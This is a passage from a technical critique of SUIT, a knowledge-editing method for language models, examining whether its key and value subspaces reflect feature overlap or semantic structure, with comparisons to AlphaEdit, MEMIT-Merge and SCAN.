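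SUIT's gain in specificity also comes almost entirely from splitting the key. In Llama 3 8B, specificity was 31.0% with AlphaEdit, 74.7% with only the key split, 44.6% with only the value restricted and 74.2% with both. Restricting the value mainly makes edits succeed more often. When added to the key split, it raised efficacy from 96.4% to 99.7% and generalisation from 77.9% to 90.3%. Both explanations predict that the key matters most for specificity, because the overlap between keys determines which other subjects an edit affects.

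The threshold experiments fit the overlap explanation slightly better. If the first directions held shared features and the later ones held subject-specific features, specificity should rise until SUIT had removed the shared features and then level off. In Llama, specificity tended to keep rising with the threshold, while generalisation fell once the threshold passed about 0.4. Generalisation was best at 0.3 to 0.4, and Park and colleagues think this peak marks a suitable subspace. In GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B, the scores barely changed with the threshold. Neither pattern shows a clear boundary between two kinds of feature. We would expect a gradual trade-off if each removed direction reduced the overlap with neighbours and also weakened the edit.

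The importance of overlap is clearest when two keys are identical. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) studied batches that contain several edits to the same subject. These edits share a key, so one matrix would have to map the same key to several values. With five edits in a batch, MEMIT's success rate fell to 46%, while a version designed to handle such conflicts achieved 98%. The failure follows from the algebra, whatever the key represents. SUIT's split could not prevent it, because identical keys have identical specific parts.

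A good control experiment would reduce the overlap by the same amount without dividing the key into two parts. ROME's covariance weighting, computed from subjects' keys, could do this by shrinking common directions. If it matched SUIT's specificity, the result could be explained without distinguishing specific from agnostic features. Removing a few random directions would be a weaker control, because they hold almost none of the energy.

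### Do the value directions represent the answers?

On the value side, SUIT moves the residual stream only within the plane of two learned directions, w₁ and w₂. To test this plane, Park and colleagues took the vector that an unrestricted search finds for each of 1,000 CounterFact edits, split it into parts inside and outside the plane, and added each part separately. The part inside had 24% of the squared length and gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 76% and 0.59 for the part outside.

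The plane is not arbitrary, since a random plane in 4,096 dimensions would contain only about 0.05% of the squared length. But both searches start from the same vector and use gradient descent to make the same answer more probable, so they would tend to find similar directions anyway. The 0.59 also shows that the plane is not necessary, because the directions that SUIT excludes work nearly as well.

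Park and colleagues interpret w₂ as the direction for the old answer. They acknowledge that the two directions have mixed roles in the Chrome example. The swap formula may explain why, though they do not discuss this. The swap can give "Apple" only as much strength as the residual stream h already has along w₂, so training favours a w₂ along which h is large. Suppose h = (10, 3, 0), where the first coordinate measures something common to all subjects, the second measures "Google" and the third measures "Apple". Swapping the second and third coordinates gives (10, 0, 3), so "Apple" leads "Google" by 3. Swapping the first and third gives (0, 3, 10), so "Apple" leads by 7. Training would favour the second swap, which removes the common component and uses a w₂ that has nothing to do with Google.

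*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion in activation patching, which replaces part of one activation vector with the same part from another input. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is 1 for Google products and −1 for Apple products, but no later computation uses it. The second coordinate is always 0, but a nonzero value would change the model's answer. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), a Google product, (1, 0), has a component of 0.71, and an Apple product, (−1, 0), has a component of −0.71. Replacing the Google product's component with the Apple product's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which changes the model's answer.

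The second coordinate now has a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, and the answer changes. The direction combines a coordinate that has no effect with one that the model doesn't normally use. It appears to represent the company because activations along it differ between the two kinds of product and patching it changes the answer. The same illusion can occur in planes and larger subspaces, because adding directions that hardly vary with the feature preserves it.

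SUIT's directions could be illusory, because the search for them optimizes only their effect on the answer and a small dot product between them. A simple check would be to run the model on real Apple products such as Safari. If w₁ represents "developed by Apple", the model's residual stream should have a larger component along w₁ for these products than for Google products.

### Evidence from other layers

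Park and colleagues support the linear representation hypothesis by citing work on word embeddings, toy networks and the last layer of a language model, along with studies that find features in other activations. They then apply it to the keys in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. Lee and colleagues object to this kind of use in general, arguing that results about other layers or unrelated features can make a linear method look theoretically justified when it isn't.

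If the hypothesis were false for a particular model, layer and feature, experimental results such as SUIT's editing scores would still be valid, but there would be less reason to choose a linear method. Lee and colleagues add that researchers who never try nonlinear methods can't rule out that one would work better.

### The case for a semantic reading

The two explanations are compatible, because keys may overlap exactly when their subjects share features. Shafran and colleagues' features for the days of the week had this structure, with one group of neurons for what all seven days share and others for individual days. Nearly all the subjects that SUIT uses are names, so a direction common to all of them could well represent "is a proper noun", as Park and colleagues suggest. The estimate that about 60% of the agnostic part is constant across subjects is consistent with such a feature. The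 subspace was computed from ParaRel but also reduces damage on CounterFact and zsRE, so it isn't just an accident of one sample.

However, a constant component need not represent names. It could equally be an offset that appears in the key of every token. Comparing the average key of subjects with the average key of ordinary words would help distinguish the two.

SCAN offers better evidence that general and specific features can be separated, because some of its transcoder features have readable labels. In Qwen3 8B, with an overlap of 0.25 as the cut-off, the features active at the subject's last token correctly classified 99% of paraphrases and 93% of prompts about other subjects, compared with 42% and 41% for all the selected features. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures for the subject's last token were 94% and 92%. These features were mostly in early layers, which Liu and colleagues think represent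 the subject, while features at the prompt's last token were mostly in later layers.

But SCAN separates general from specific features by the token at which they are active, whereas SUIT divides the key at a single token into general and specific parts. The two general language features that Liu and colleagues describe were not active anywhere in the subjects' names, so SUIT can't be removing them there. Transcoders also replace the MLP without using its key vector. SCAN therefore supports the idea that some features are general and others specific, but not the claim that a singular value decomposition of keys separates them.

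Labelled features of the key vectors themselves, such as those from Shafran and colleagues' factorisation, would allow a more direct test. If the semantic reading is right, features for properties that most subjects share should lie mainly in the agnostic subspace, and features for individual subjects mainly outside it. A simpler test would be to train a linear probe on each part of the key to distinguish browsers from other software, and then check by intervention whether the model uses what the probe finds. If SUIT leaves the "web browser" feature in the key, as that feature's low energy suggests, the probe should work well on the specific part.
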